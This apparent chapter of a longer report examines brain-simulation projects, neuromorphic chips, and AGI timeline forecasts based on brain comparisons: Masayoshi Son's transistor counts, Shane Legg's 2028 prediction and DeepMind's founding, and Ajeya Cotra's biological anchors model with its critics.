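Unlike programs such as NEST, neuromorphic computers have circuits that imitate neurons and send each other spikes. A circuit uses little power when no spikes arrive. In December 2023 Western Sydney University in Australia announced DeepSouth, a neuromorphic machine that it expected to run at 228 trillion synaptic operations a second. One synaptic operation delivers one signal across one synapse. The university said this rivalled the rate in a human brain, which is reasonable if 100 trillion synapses each receive about two signals a second. On Carlsmith's figures, the brain's rate could be 20 times lower or four times higher.

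In 2024 Intel built Hala Point for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. It has up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. In August 2025 Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, with more than two billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, and compared it to the brain of a macaque. Both machines are much closer to an animal's brain in their number of neurons than in their number of synapses. Hala Point has about 110 synapses for each neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, while a neuron in a human brain has 1,000 to 10,000.

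Jülich now has JUPITER, the exascale machine that Diesmann was waiting for, and he is leading an effort to simulate the brain on it. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that his team had shown that a network matching the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could be "scaled up and run on JUPITER". Most readers would assume from this that the network had already run.

The figure for JUPITER is an extrapolation from work on older hardware. For *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran their largest simulation on 1,024 graphics chips of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. It had 230 million neurons, a little over 1% of the number in the human cortex. The computing centre's rules kept them from using more of the machine. To find out whether larger networks would fit, they had four chips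 build only their share of a much bigger network and measured the time and memory this took. No spikes passed between neurons in these tests.

The network on Leonardo also had random connections. In the same paper, Golosio and colleagues simulated a more realistic model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. This model had only 4.1 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 chips.

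Researchers in China have run the largest brain simulations. An earlier project, Digital Brain, simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses, using 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

At full speed those nodes could do about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the simulation averaged 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1% of that. Most of the work in a brain simulation is moving data. The average message between processors was 357 bytes long, and the network works efficiently only with messages of several thousand bytes. Each spike also makes the program access scattered places in memory and do very little arithmetic at each one. Comparing a supercomputer's advertised speed with an estimate of the brain's can therefore overstate the machine's speed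 in a simulation by a factor of 100.

### Random wiring

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | Statistics from cat cortex |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | Random |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 0.23 billion | 2.6 trillion | Random |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Scans between small regions, statistics within them |

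A person has about as many neurons after learning to read Greek as before. Learning mostly changes which neurons connect and how strongly, and a neuron count doesn't measure this. Similarly, an artificial neural network has as many parameters at the start of training as at the end, but they start as random numbers, and the network can't yet do anything useful.

The LineShine simulation used more anatomical data than the other three because it started from scans of human brains. The researchers divided the brain into 19,968 small regions and used the scans to estimate how strongly each region connects to the others. An average region holds about 870,000 neurons in the cortex and about 46 million elsewhere. A complete table of connections between regions would have around 400 million entries, or one for every 250,000 synapses in the model. The scans don't show which neuron in one region connects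 to which neuron in another, so the program has to assign those connections at random.

The simulation also draws the strength of each synapse at random from a bell curve, and the strengths never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought biologists knew too little about how synapses change across the whole brain to model it.

Because the synapses' strengths were random, the researchers could save memory. When a neuron fires, the program can regenerate its synapses from a stored starting number, use them and discard them, and it will get the same synapses the next time. In tests on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. Izhikevich had used a similar method years earlier, when he rebuilt his model's anatomy at every time step. The method works only because the simulated brain has learned nothing. If it had learned a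 face or a word, the program would have to store the resulting strengths, because a random number generator would not reproduce them.

A better map of the brain's connections would help but would not be enough. Biologists' map of the neural connections in the worm *C. elegans* did not show how strong each connection was or how the neurons responded. Even enormous amounts of computing would not supply the missing strengths. If a simulated brain had to learn them from experience, as a child does, it would need years of simulated time, a body or some substitute for one, and a correct account of how synapses change during learning. At the K computer's pace, simulating 20 years would take 48,000 years.

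### What the programmes were for

Large simulations are useful in neuroscience even with crude wiring, and the researchers can fairly say that they were not trying to build an intelligent machine. Kunkel and colleagues point out that a neuron in the cortex gets only about half of its input from nearby neurons. In a model of one small patch, researchers have to make up the other half, usually with random noise. Only a much larger model can include the neurons that supply it.

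Some researchers have used the extra computing power to add detail instead of size. A simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku had only nine million neurons, but they were the more realistic kind that Markram had said IBM's model lacked. Fugaku used about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron, compared with around 280,000 on LineShine. The comparison is rough because the two simulations may have run at different speeds relative to real time. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle that worked on the mouse model, says scientists can use it to study how seizures spread and what goes wrong in disease.

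The Human Brain Project's most advanced medical work also concerns seizures. When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may remove the tissue where the seizures start, but that tissue can be hard to find. Researchers build a model from scans of the patient's brain, simulate seizures in it and use the results to estimate where the patient's seizures begin. A trial in 13 French hospitals, expected to include 356 patients, is testing whether this improves the results of surgery. Its findings had not been reported when the evaluators finished their work in July 2024. If the method succeeds, it will strongly support simulating brains but offer little support for simulating every neuron, because the model uses only a few equations for each region of the brain, which takes far less computing.

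Feng and colleagues also give epilepsy as a reason for their much larger simulation. They ran the model under normal and epileptic conditions and found more irregular, clustered firing in the epileptic version. The comparison they show covers 5,638 neurons from four small regions. It suggests that the model can imitate some features of the disorder, but it is not yet evidence that simulating the other 86 billion neurons would teach doctors anything.

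The goal of SyNAPSE was always to build chips. In 2014 IBM announced TrueNorth, a chip that ran on about 70 milliwatts. It had the million neurons Modha had planned, but only 256 million synapses instead of 10 billion. In Europe the Human Brain Project paid for software that let outside researchers use two existing neuromorphic machines. One of them, SpiNNaker, was the first to simulate a standard model of a small piece of cortex in real time. The other, BrainScaleS, runs 10,000 times faster than biology, so it could simulate a day of learning in about nine seconds, though only in small networks.

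The project's researchers originally wanted such machines mainly for studying the brain. As the AI industry grew, they became more interested in using them to run AI with less electricity. A company that came out of the SpiNNaker work is now testing the second generation of the chip with BMW and the chipmaker Infineon.

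## SoftBank's and DeepMind's long-range plans

In 2010 Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese telecommunications group SoftBank, told shareholders that by 2018 a single computer chip would have more transistors than the main part of the human brain has cells. He later gave this prediction as his reason for spending $32 billion on the chip designer ARM. Also in 2010, Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build human-level AI. Legg had expected such AI in the 2020s since reading Kurzweil's 1999 book.

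Son and Legg both started from the growth of computer hardware. Son compared the number of parts in a chip with the number in a brain, while Legg considered what researchers could do with more computing power and data.

### Son's 30 billion transistors

Son gave his forecast at SoftBank's annual meeting, in a speech about the company's next 30 years and the world's next 300. In SoftBank's published version, he said that the human cerebrum has about 30 billion cells and that, by Moore's law, a chip would have more than 30 billion transistors in 2018. He had done the same calculation 20 years earlier and got the same answer. He thought the comparison was fair because he believed that the synapses of brain cells, like transistors, are either on or off.

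Son was nearly right about the chips. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017 and still the company's main AI chip in 2018, had 21 billion transistors. Its successor, released in 2020, had 54 billion. The processor in a 2018 iPhone had about 7 billion. Flash memory chips had passed 30 billion transistors years earlier, because each of their storage cells is a transistor. By Son's measure, a memory card overtook the brain before any processor did, although it does almost no computing.

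Son's figure for the brain was too high for the cerebrum and too low for the whole brain. Researchers have counted roughly 16 to 20 billion neurons in the cortex, which has nearly all of the cerebrum's neurons, and about 86 billion in the whole brain. Press reports usually left out the distinction. Quartz wrote that chips would have more transistors than a brain has cells, and CNN reported the same forecast. These errors make little difference to the date when chips would pass the brain. The V100 already had as many transistors in 2017 as the cortex has neurons, and the largest processors passed 86 billion transistors in the early 2020s.

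Son made a bigger mistake in choosing which parts to count. If synapses are the brain's on-off switches, he should have compared transistors with synapses. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, which is 5,000 to 50,000 times the number of transistors in the V100. Synapses are also not simple switches, because their strengths vary.

A neuron does far more than a transistor, because it combines signals from thousands of synapses. IBM's TrueNorth chip used 5.4 billion transistors to imitate a million very simple neurons, or 5,400 per neuron. At that rate, 30 billion neurons would take about 160 trillion transistors. But a transistor can switch a billion times a second, while a neuron in the cortex fires about once a second or less, so a chip can use the same transistors to do the work of many neurons in turn. Son's comparison leaves out both differences, so a chip with 30 billion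 transistors could be far more or far less powerful than a cerebrum.

Son also extended the trend a century ahead. He expected computing power to grow a millionfold every 30 years, or 10²⁰-fold in 100 years, and said that a chip would by then have 10²⁰ times as many transistors as the brain has cells. Even if each transistor were a single silicon atom, that chip would weigh about 140 tonnes. Son told shareholders that the exact number didn't matter, because computers would far surpass the brain anyway.

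SiliconANGLE's *Softbank's Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010) reported that Son expected machines with humanlike perception and emotion in 20 or 30 years, well after 2018. In his speech, he called them "brain computers" and said they would gather knowledge and program themselves. He did not explain how engineers would get from a chip with enough transistors to a computer that could do this.

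### ARM and the Vision Fund

In the 2010 speech, Son said he wanted SoftBank to be one of the world's ten most valuable companies within 30 years. It would stay in the information industry and build a group of 5,000 companies, usually by buying 20% to 40% of each. This strategy did not depend on the transistor count. Son told shareholders that SoftBank's leaders were "not futurists" and that carrying out the vision mattered more than predicting accurately.

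In 2016, SoftBank bought ARM, which designs processors that other companies make and sell, including those in nearly all smartphones. Son explained the purchase in February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress, a trade show in Barcelona. According to Reuters' *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), he repeated that chips would overtake the brain's neurons in 2018 and said, "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM." Total Telecom's *Masayoshi Son is smart but machines will soon be smarter* (2017) reported that he said the same belief was why he started the Vision Fund, which had nearly $100 billion to invest in technology, largely from Saudi Arabia.

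He also predicted that within 30 years computers would have an IQ of 10,000. IQ scores compare people with one another, and 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, so the number has no real meaning. Jennifer Belissent, an analyst at Forrester Research who was in the audience, told Reuters that what people could do with the devices mattered, not how many there were.

In the same speech, Son gave a more ordinary reason to buy ARM. Mobile operators were earning less from each customer, and smartphone sales were growing slowly. He expected ARM to deliver about a trillion chips over 20 years for cars, household appliances and other connected objects. That would be a good reason to buy ARM even if chips never came close to the brain. The brain comparison is a poor reason to choose ARM in particular, because most ARM processors of the time were small and low-power, and the chips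 closest to 30 billion transistors came from companies like Nvidia.

The Vision Fund bought a large stake in Nvidia in 2017 but sold the shares in early 2019 for about $3.6 billion. Five years later Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world, mainly because AI developers needed its chips. Son had been right that computing power would become extremely valuable, but he could not have worked out from his comparison with the brain which company would profit or how long to hold its shares.

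The fund looks more like the investment strategy of 2010 than a bet on brain-sized chips. Fortune (2017) connected it to the old slides and reported that Son planned a new fund every two or three years and stakes in more than 1,000 companies within a decade. In CNBC's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet* (2025), someone familiar with SoftBank said its AI investments shared a theme that came from Son himself, which was companies using AI to compete better and please their customers. Almost any company could fit that description. WeWork, one of SoftBank's best-known investments, rented out office space and went bankrupt in 2023.

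In the year to March 2023, SoftBank's Vision Fund business lost about $32 billion, as much as SoftBank had paid for ARM. Rising interest rates had pushed down the value of technology companies everywhere, and many of the fund's companies had little to do with advanced AI. The loss therefore does little to discredit Son's view of where computers were heading, but it is good evidence that this view did not help him pick companies.

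ARM turned out much better. SoftBank sold some of its ARM shares to the public in September 2023 at a price that valued the company at about $54 billion, and ARM's market value passed $100 billion the next year. Investors were excited about AI by then, but ARM was also earning more from each phone and selling designs for data centres, and those two changes alone could have made the purchase a success.

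SoftBank has since put much more money directly into AI. In October 2025 it sold a later holding of Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion to help pay for its investment in OpenAI. By the end of that year, SoftBank and its partners had completed a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. By this time hundreds of millions of people were using AI, so Son no longer needed a transistor count to argue that it would be important.

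The brain comparison seems to have made Son more confident about long-term investment in computing, which may have helped him hold on to ARM. It is much harder to find a purchase he would not have made without the comparison. He has changed other parts of his long-range plans when it suited him. In the 2010 speech, he announced an academy to train his successors, and he had intended to hand over the business in his sixties. But according to Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*, he was still in charge at 68 and had no plans to leave.

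### How Shane Legg arrived at 2028

Legg was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that around 2001 the book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He concluded that methods that could use both would become more and more valuable, so researchers would probably find them. He expected better methods to then make computing and data more valuable, which would attract more investment.

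Legg also expected that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train a program on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually lead to human-level AI. He was comparing how much data machines and people learn from, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly asked when computers would be fast enough to run a mind. Legg's comparison is closer to how companies later built language models.

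That account comes from an interview more than 20 years after the event, when the success of language models was already clear. Legg's emphasis was different in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), where he discussed computing power and neuroscience at length but did not mention the growth of data.

The post includes a chart of the fastest computers of the previous 50 years. Legg predicted that top speeds would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The first prediction was a little early, since Fugaku fell short of that speed in 2020. He also noticed that a personal computer with two good graphics cards could do about 10¹³ FLOP/s, and that such cards could provide a roughly hundredfold speedup in training deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network. Developers later trained neural networks on graphics chips.

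Legg concluded from this that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, because it would make the search easier and allow the algorithms to be less efficient.

Legg's claim that computers are fast enough relied on an estimate of the brain's computing power that he did not state. He mentioned the number of neurons in all human brains combined, which he put at about 10²⁰, but only to show readers how large 10²⁰ FLOP/s is. He ruled out one reason the estimate might be much too low, quantum computing in the brain, by reporting that a physicist had found no good evidence for it. A reader then asked whether neurons might solve problems through protein folding, without any quantum effects, which could require several more orders of magnitude of computing. Legg answered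 only about quantum effects.

Neuroscience mattered more to Legg's argument as a source of algorithms. Researchers had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions work. Legg took this as a hint that AI should use it too. He thought the cortex would be much harder to understand and did not expect neuroscientists to help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would develop something that could do the cortex's job.

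For a decade, Legg had been predicting that human-level AI would arrive in 2025. He now worked out his beliefs more carefully and found that 2025 was the most likely year, while the average of his distribution was 2028. He gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, asked how he could be so confident when other experts disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, though he admitted they might not be a fair sample.

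The blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic. Al Fin argued that programmers would therefore have no working example to copy and would take longer to build a machine. The rapid progress of language models partly answers this objection, because their developers did not copy the cortex. Al Fin also misread Legg's hardware forecast, writing that machines with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would be "commonplace" by 2020, when Legg had meant only the single fastest computer.

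In 2011 Legg repeated his forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. He said his distribution was log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of later dates. The year by which such a curve gives a 50% chance falls between those two dates, at about 2027, although Legg gave it as 2028 in a 2011 interview. He had also become less sure of the latest date. In 2009 he left only a small chance of human-level AI arriving after 2036, but in the interview he left a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050.

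### The founding of DeepMind

TIME reported that Legg took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, where he started a PhD on AI in 2003. He met Hassabis in 2009 while both were researchers at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Suleyman the next year. Legg might not have met Hassabis without Kurzweil's argument about hardware.

The forecast's influence on the company is less clear. Legg's other reason for founding an organisation was safety. In a 2009 post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he proposed something like a venture capital company for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term he helped to popularise for human-level AI. It would support several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and concentrate on safety once one got close to AGI. He thought backing a single, provably safe design was almost certain to fail.

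*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk that Legg gave to about 50 people in London in October 2009. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from rewards. He expected many groups to be working on brainlike AI by then. The most promising groups would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than desktops, where a program that had been almost human-level might suddenly become far more capable. Legg expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe.

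The desktop speed in that scenario equals Carlsmith's later estimate of the speed that is probably enough to match the brain. One reader, Richie, suggested that human-level AI might instead need 10,000 supercomputers running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each. He gave no calculation, but if he was right, faster computers would not have produced the sudden jump that Legg feared.

Hassabis gave a similar account in the interview *Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*. He recalled that the founders extrapolated progress in computing and algorithms, and in 2010 predicted that AGI would take about 20 years. He did not mention an estimate of the brain's speed. The brain is important to him as the only proof that general intelligence is possible and as the standard an AGI has to meet.

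In the same interview, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck in AI, whereas Legg had thought in 2009 that it was no longer the issue. Legg was asking whether AGI was possible at all, while Hassabis was talking about what slows a company down. DeepMind needs computing power to train larger models and to test new ideas, because an idea that works in a small system may fail in a large one. This work takes far more computing power than running a finished AI system.

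The forecast gave the founders a reason to start early, when few investors or researchers took AGI seriously. But anyone who had read Kurzweil could have made the same extrapolation, so the forecast cannot explain why DeepMind succeeded. DeepMind also had unusually good researchers, chose to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning, and from 2014 had Google's money and computers.

### DeepMind's forecasts since 2025

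*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., April 2025), which Legg co-wrote, set out how Google DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm from AGI. It described two kinds of evidence as natural "building blocks" for predicting when AGI will arrive: the long, fairly smooth fall in the price of computing, and approximate bounds on how much computation the human brain does.

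They then listed forecasts that used this evidence, including Moravec's and Kurzweil's. The earliest came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1970 that an intelligent machine would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years. Good started from an estimate of 10¹² neurons in the brain and assumed that electronic parts would keep shrinking, a method much like Son's. His forecast was too early even though his neuron count was more than ten times too high, an error that would have pushed the predicted date later.

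Besides comparing computers with the brain, Shah and colleagues cited surveys of AI researchers, whose combined forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. As a warning about forecasts in general, they also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and that a great many predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Legg's 2009 forecast and the 20 years that Hassabis remembers both fit this pattern, but Legg has kept the same date as it came closer instead of continuing to predict AI in another 20 years.

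The authors concluded that AGI was plausible by 2030, though the date was highly uncertain. They defined it as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because there might be little time, they favoured safety methods that developers could quickly add to existing systems. Estimates of the brain's computation support this plan but are not essential to it. The authors had stronger evidence than these estimates that AI might advance quickly, since the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year and models had kept improving as they grew.

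Legg repeated his forecast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected "full AGI" three to six years later. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that people typically can, while full AGI can do everything any human mind has done, such as inventing a new theory in physics. To test for minimal AGI, Legg would first give the system thousands of tasks that ordinary people can do. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two looking for one it failed.

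Legg has kept the same date for more than 20 years, but his confidence in it has grown. By his definition, human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Ruling out the years through 2025 on his 2011 curve would have lowered the chance of its arriving by the end of 2028 to a little over a third, but he still gave 50%. He may also have been aiming at an easier target, because in 2009 he had written only of "roughly human level" AI.

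Legg did compare computers with the brain in this interview, but to argue that AI would go far beyond people. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave four figures for a brain and a large data centre:

| | Brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | 1 million |
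| Signal frequency | 100 per second | 10 billion per second | 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

These figures make it hard to believe that the brain is the upper limit of intelligence. They don't show how much more intelligent a data centre could become, because a machine that weighs more and uses ten million times as much electricity as the brain may just be less efficient. Legg said the result would also depend on learning how to build intelligent systems.

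Hassabis now gives a date close to Legg's. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. By May 2026 he thought it could arrive in four years or sooner. He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to AI agents that were already working.

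## Open Philanthropy's biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used her colleague Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed to forecast when a developer could afford to train an AI system that would change the world.

The foundation was funding AI safety research, and the best way to spend that money depends on how much time is left. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander put the foundation's resources at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in the field.

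Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which she defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She took this to mean software that could raise world economic growth from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30%. Her median date for its arrival was about 2050. That now looks too late, mainly because AI methods improved much faster than she expected.

### Six guesses at the training compute

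In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) first estimated how much compute a developer would need to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six biological anchors, quantities from biology that might indicate the answer. She weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to be roughly right, and reserved 10% of the total weight for the possibility that all six were too low.

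| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, learning from examples that last seconds or minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
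| Neural network, medium horizon | The same powerful network, with examples that last hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples that last about a year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

For comparison, DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Even the lowest anchor is 100,000 times higher.

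The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years if it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because machines need far more experience than people do, though she called the figure somewhat arbitrary. For example, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes.

She raised the figure again, to 10²⁸ FLOP, by ruling out anything below 10²³ and lowering the probability of values up to 10²⁷. Training AlphaStar cost only about $1 million, and if that much computing were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already.

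For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. She rounded the 600 million years since the first neurons to 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's figure against the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. If living things used all of this energy for computation as efficiently as the human body does, the total would be 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Her figure may therefore be at least five times too high, which is a small error for an estimate this rough.

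### How long each example lasts

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would need running compute of about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. Judging by the networks of 2020, a system that powerful would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She then estimated how many examples it would have to learn from:

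training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples needed grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. The seconds are "subjective", meaning that each is the time the system needs to take in as much material as a person does in one second. A fast computer can get through thousands of subjective seconds in one second of real time.

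Cotra was least sure how long an example would have to last. She called this the effective horizon length, meaning roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. One word may be enough for a program that predicts the next word, while a program that has to master a new profession may need years. Her median horizons were 32 seconds, nine hours and one year, and they account for the ten-million-fold difference between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

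She favoured the middle range because developers might find ways to train for long tasks using shorter ones. OpenAI had trained a program to play Dota, a video game with matches of about 20 minutes, using a horizon of about two minutes. The program's strategy was mediocre, but its quick tactical play was good enough to beat people.

The genome anchor combines a long horizon with very few parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and evolution produced the brain by searching through genomes, not by adjusting each synapse. Cotra found a reason to doubt this anchor by applying it to mice, whose genome is about the same size. For mice, the anchor implied that a developer could train a program to pick up new video games for about $2 million, but nobody had done so despite various attempts.

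David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he mainly criticized Cotra's "ecumenical" approach of combining the anchors in a weighted mixture. He argued that the anchors are rival theories, so a mixture can give a sensible-looking date that none of them supports. Transformative AI should arrive long before 2050 if training takes 10²⁸ FLOP, but it may not arrive this century if training takes 10⁴¹.

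### What a developer could afford

Cotra next estimated when somebody could pay for that much computing. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, a thousand times as much as AlphaStar, and after that she extended slower trends to 2100:

| Trend after 2025 | Assumption | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 2 years at first | 1.41 times |
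| Computing that a dollar buys | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32 times |
| Training compute required, as algorithms improve | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 1.22 to 1.41 times |

Together, these trends multiply effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, by about 2.3 to 2.6 each year. Cotra also set a limit on each trend. For example, she thought nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

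*Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reports about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 so that it would not look too precise. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled that she had also given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and she moved her median earlier, to about 2040.

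### Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the whole method was invalid. He argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and machines use computation differently, so the amount a brain uses is very weak evidence of how much a machine will need. Similarly, he argued, nobody could have predicted when human-level AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts.

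He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI, and the computing required would depend on that approach. He later summed up his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her date was too late.

In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the forecast useful for setting limits. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a comparable amount of computation ought to be enough to produce it again. This is a fair argument for treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper limit, but it gives little support to a median of 2050, which depends on anchors millions of times lower.

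Carl Shulman also replied under Yudkowsky's essay, pointing out that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few powers of ten. He therefore thought computing power deserved the most attention in any forecast.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, considered what it would have taken to match Fritz, the chess program that won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern algorithms would have cut the computing cost to about a fiftieth. Modern hardware running the old algorithms would have cut it more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems much more important for matching Fritz. But better algorithms matter more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old ones barely improve however much computing they get. Cotra's forecast is more like the 2015 case, since it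 concerned a system far beyond anything that existed in 2020.

In his 2022 review, Alexander considered another answer, that a new approach is just a more efficient way of doing something already possible. A computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so every better Go program is a form of algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model already includes. This answer works only if the model's rate of algorithmic progress is roughly right.

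### The inputs behind the date

Cotra wrote in her report that she had done very little research on how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed for transformative AI, and that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computing to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear test.

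The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noticed how much depended on such choices. He argued that the elaborate model mainly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. With enough decades of exponential growth, even the computation required by the evolution anchor becomes affordable. He also mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms as a weakness and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

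Changing the inputs to Cotra's model can move its median date by decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and kept Cotra's anchors unchanged, which moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

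| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for computing prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the training compute required to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, although they were asked only about image classification. They greatly underestimated spending, as by 2023 a developer had already spent more on one training run than they had predicted for the end of 2024. Hadshar also reports that they did not believe the model's output. Their inputs implied about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they said 3.75% when asked directly.

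Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident. It used a range of values for the required training compute but single values for other important inputs, such as how quickly computing prices would halve. Accounting for uncertainty in those inputs makes very early and very late dates more likely. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022), he adjusted the model and got a median of 2036 for when developers could afford the necessary computing, with a 10% chance that they could by 2025.

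### Less than 1% by 2043

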